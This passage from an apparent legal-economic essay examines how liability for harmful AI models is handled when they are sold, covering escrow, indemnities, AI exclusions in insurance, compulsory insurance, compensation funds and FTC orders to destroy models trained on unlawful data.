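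The third row is worse than it looks because, if A has not tested, the thinly funded buyer wins the auction. It can offer up to $49.6 million, while a buyer that can pay will offer $42 million. Liability that follows the model can therefore send the model to the buyer least able to compensate anyone. Owners who break up the business, as Roe feared, also avoid the discount. A court or regulator approving a sale should ask how much money the buyer will keep in the company that runs the model. Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for Character.AI's app and models, was less than three weeks old on the day of the auction. Its backers may fund it well, but neither its age nor its bid guarantees that.

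### Indemnities, escrow and deal insurance

A price cut fixes the buyer's compensation for hidden hazards on closing day, when the parties know least about the model. An indemnity lets them wait to see what harm appears, but if the seller will soon dissolve, its promise is worth little unless someone holds money to back it.

Escrow provides that money for a short time. According to Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), the median escrow in 2025 was 11.1 per cent of the deal's value without deal insurance and 2.8 per cent with it. For uninsured deals, Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) found medians of 12 months for the escrow period, 15 months for how long the seller's general promises last, and 10 per cent for the cap on indemnities. These figures describe company sales in general, not AI deals.

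On a $50 million sale, those medians would mean about $5.6 million in escrow for a year and a $5 million limit on what the buyer could claim. If the flaw caused $40 million of harm in the first six months, the buyer would recover an eighth of it. If the harm came in the second year, A's shareholders would already have the escrow money.

Representation and warranty insurance pays the buyer if the seller's statements in the contract turn out to be untrue. The insurance broker Lockton reports that about 65 per cent of the policies it arranged in 2024 and 2025 were for deals in which the seller gave no indemnity (*Transaction Liability Market Update 2025*, 2025). In those deals, the buyer could recover only from the insurer, except in cases of fraud. Cover for the seller's general statements typically lasts three years, and the buyer bears the first losses, up to about 0.45 to 0.60 per cent of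 the business's value.

Three years of protection is better than one, and an insurer is more likely than a dissolved company to be around to pay. But if the seller gives no indemnity, an honest mistake about the model's safety costs it nothing after closing. The only remaining pressure on the seller is the insurer's examination before the deal, and insurers have the same trouble inspecting a model as buyers do.

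Insurers are responding partly by covering less. Lockton notes that some exclude copyright claims when the business has trained an important model of its own on public data. Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny and possibly exclusions for any loss from the development, use or performance of the target's AI systems. With such exclusions, buyers would have to go back to indemnities, escrow and repairs before closing. A seller with good records of testing and training data has a better chance of keeping the cover, so sellers have a reason to create such records. DAC Beachcroft's *Transactional Liability Predictions 2026* is more optimistic and describes insurers developing tailored cover for AI risks.

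These arrangements protect the buyer, and none of them pays an injured user directly. They help the user only if the buyer is liable to her and could not otherwise pay.

### Liability insurance without AI

Ordinary liability insurance is closer to what the user needs, because it pays claims by people the policyholder has hurt. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered it by default. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which plainly includes chatbots because it applies to any trained model able to create "text, images, audio, video or code".

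Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three forms. The first removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. The second removes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from coverage for a company's products and finished work. If C's policy had the first form, C would have to pay the injured user itself.

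The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion. Policyholder Pulse reports that it applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. It is for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans, so it matters more to a shareholder suing over a company's statements about AI than to someone hurt by a chatbot.

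It isn't clear how many insurers will use these exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the three forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expected some version to spread quickly but thought some insurers might instead cover AI for an extra premium. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that claims may fall into gaps between policies as insurers make different choices.

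Insurers can withdraw cover quickly, as they did with pollution insurance. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* reports that at least a dozen American insurers offered it by 1983, three years after Superfund became law. By the end of 1984, London's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had withdrawn. Only about eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, and two of those covered heavy risks such as chemical plants.

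Small AI companies may not resist an exclusion much. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A start-up in the same position has good reason to choose the cheaper policy with the exclusion.

### Compulsory insurance and funds

The law could require a company to have insurance, or a minimum amount of assets, before it offers a model to the public. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, because insurers can then charge careless companies more. When insurers cannot observe this, compulsory insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful, since the insurer pays for the harm whatever the company did. Either requirement can also shut out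 companies with few assets whose work is worth doing.

Insurers can check some of the precautions an AI company takes, such as whether it keeps the base model, runs a standard set of tests, scans the weights and answers complaints promptly, but they have little chance of judging whether a model has a rare trigger. Compulsory insurance would therefore be most useful alongside a published list of precautions, with the company bearing part of each loss so that it still has something to lose. A company serving a million users should probably need a policy, but a hobbyist who runs a model at home should not.

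A sale needs another rule, because an insurance policy that ends when A dissolves would not cover someone injured two years later. The law could require A to buy insurance for later claims before it pays its shareholders. The cost would come out of the sale proceeds even if the buyer paid the full price, so the rule would work in the rows of the table where the buyer's liability does not.

A law requiring insurance cannot work if insurers refuse to sell it. A fund financed by a charge on AI companies could pay when there is no insurer or solvent defendant. Superfund began with a similar trust fund for sites whose polluters could not pay. Sigman cites an estimate that missing or insolvent parties accounted for an average of 14 per cent of costs at federal sites, but the estimate excludes sites where nobody could pay anything. The share for AI could be much higher because many start-ups fail.

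Unlike the other tools, a fund reliably gets money to the injured person, but a flat charge does little to encourage care because careful companies pay as much as careless ones. The charge could vary with a company's testing and incident record, and the fund could sue any solvent company that had caused the harm.

### Orders to destroy a model

A company with no cash may still have a valuable model, and a regulator can threaten to make the company delete it. Everalbum's 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. According to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), this was apparently the first FTC settlement to require deletion of technology built with unlawfully obtained data as well as the data itself. Weil notes in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully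 Acquired Data* (2021) that earlier orders had let companies keep such algorithms. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the new remedy to making a company give up money it had gained by deception.

In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13 who had used Kurbo's weight-loss programme. Jones notes that the European Data Protection Board has said a company might have to delete its model if it used personal data unlawfully.

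An order to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data can deter a company with too little money for damages to deter it. A start-up with $2 million in cash and a model worth $50 million stands to lose the $50 million. But the order depends on how the company got its data, not on whether the model is safe, and a model trained on lawful text can still encourage self-harm. Destroying a model also removes an asset that might have paid for injuries.

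Selling the model weakens the threat of an order to destroy it, because the seller keeps the money and the buyer holds the model. If the order comes before the sale, the seller has no right to pass the model on. Regulators can also draft orders with later owners in mind. The 2025 court order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc.*, a case about dating services, defines the defendants to include "their successors and assigns" and covers the named services even if their names change.

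Those words alone may not bind a new owner. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), a labour case, the Supreme Court held that whether an order with similar wording binds a new owner depends on the new owner's relationship to the old one and on the new owner's conduct, such as helping to evade the order. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Court upheld an order requiring a company to reinstate a worker whom the previous owner had unlawfully dismissed. The company had known about the case when it bought the business, and it had kept the business running. By analogy, a buyer that takes over a chatbot knowing about a destruction order would probably have to obey it. Someone who bought only the weights, without knowing about the order, would have a better argument against it.

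If no order exists when the model is sold, the regulator would normally need a case against the buyer over the buyer's own use of it. A free-and-clear sale would give the buyer another argument. The state attorneys general therefore had good reason to raise the FTC orders before the Character.AI sale. According to Jones, the company told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from. If any models were trained on children's chats, the judge could use those records to separate them from the rest.

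Published copies are much harder to reach. An order can require a company that published its weights to delete its own copy and take down the download page. Hosting sites could use the files' digital fingerprints to find exact duplicates, but fine-tuning all the weights changes the fingerprint. People who have already downloaded the model are not parties to the case, and the regulator may not know who they are.

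Suppose A had trained its model on unlawfully collected medical conversations. A deletion order before the sale would have stopped B from acquiring the model. A deletion order against B after the open release would remove B's copy but leave C's chatbot running. The Everalbum wording could describe C's version, which also derives partly from the unlawful data, but a regulator would need to identify C and bring a separate case. Meanwhile, someone could distil C's chatbot into a new model, whose developer would argue that they had never used the medical conversations.
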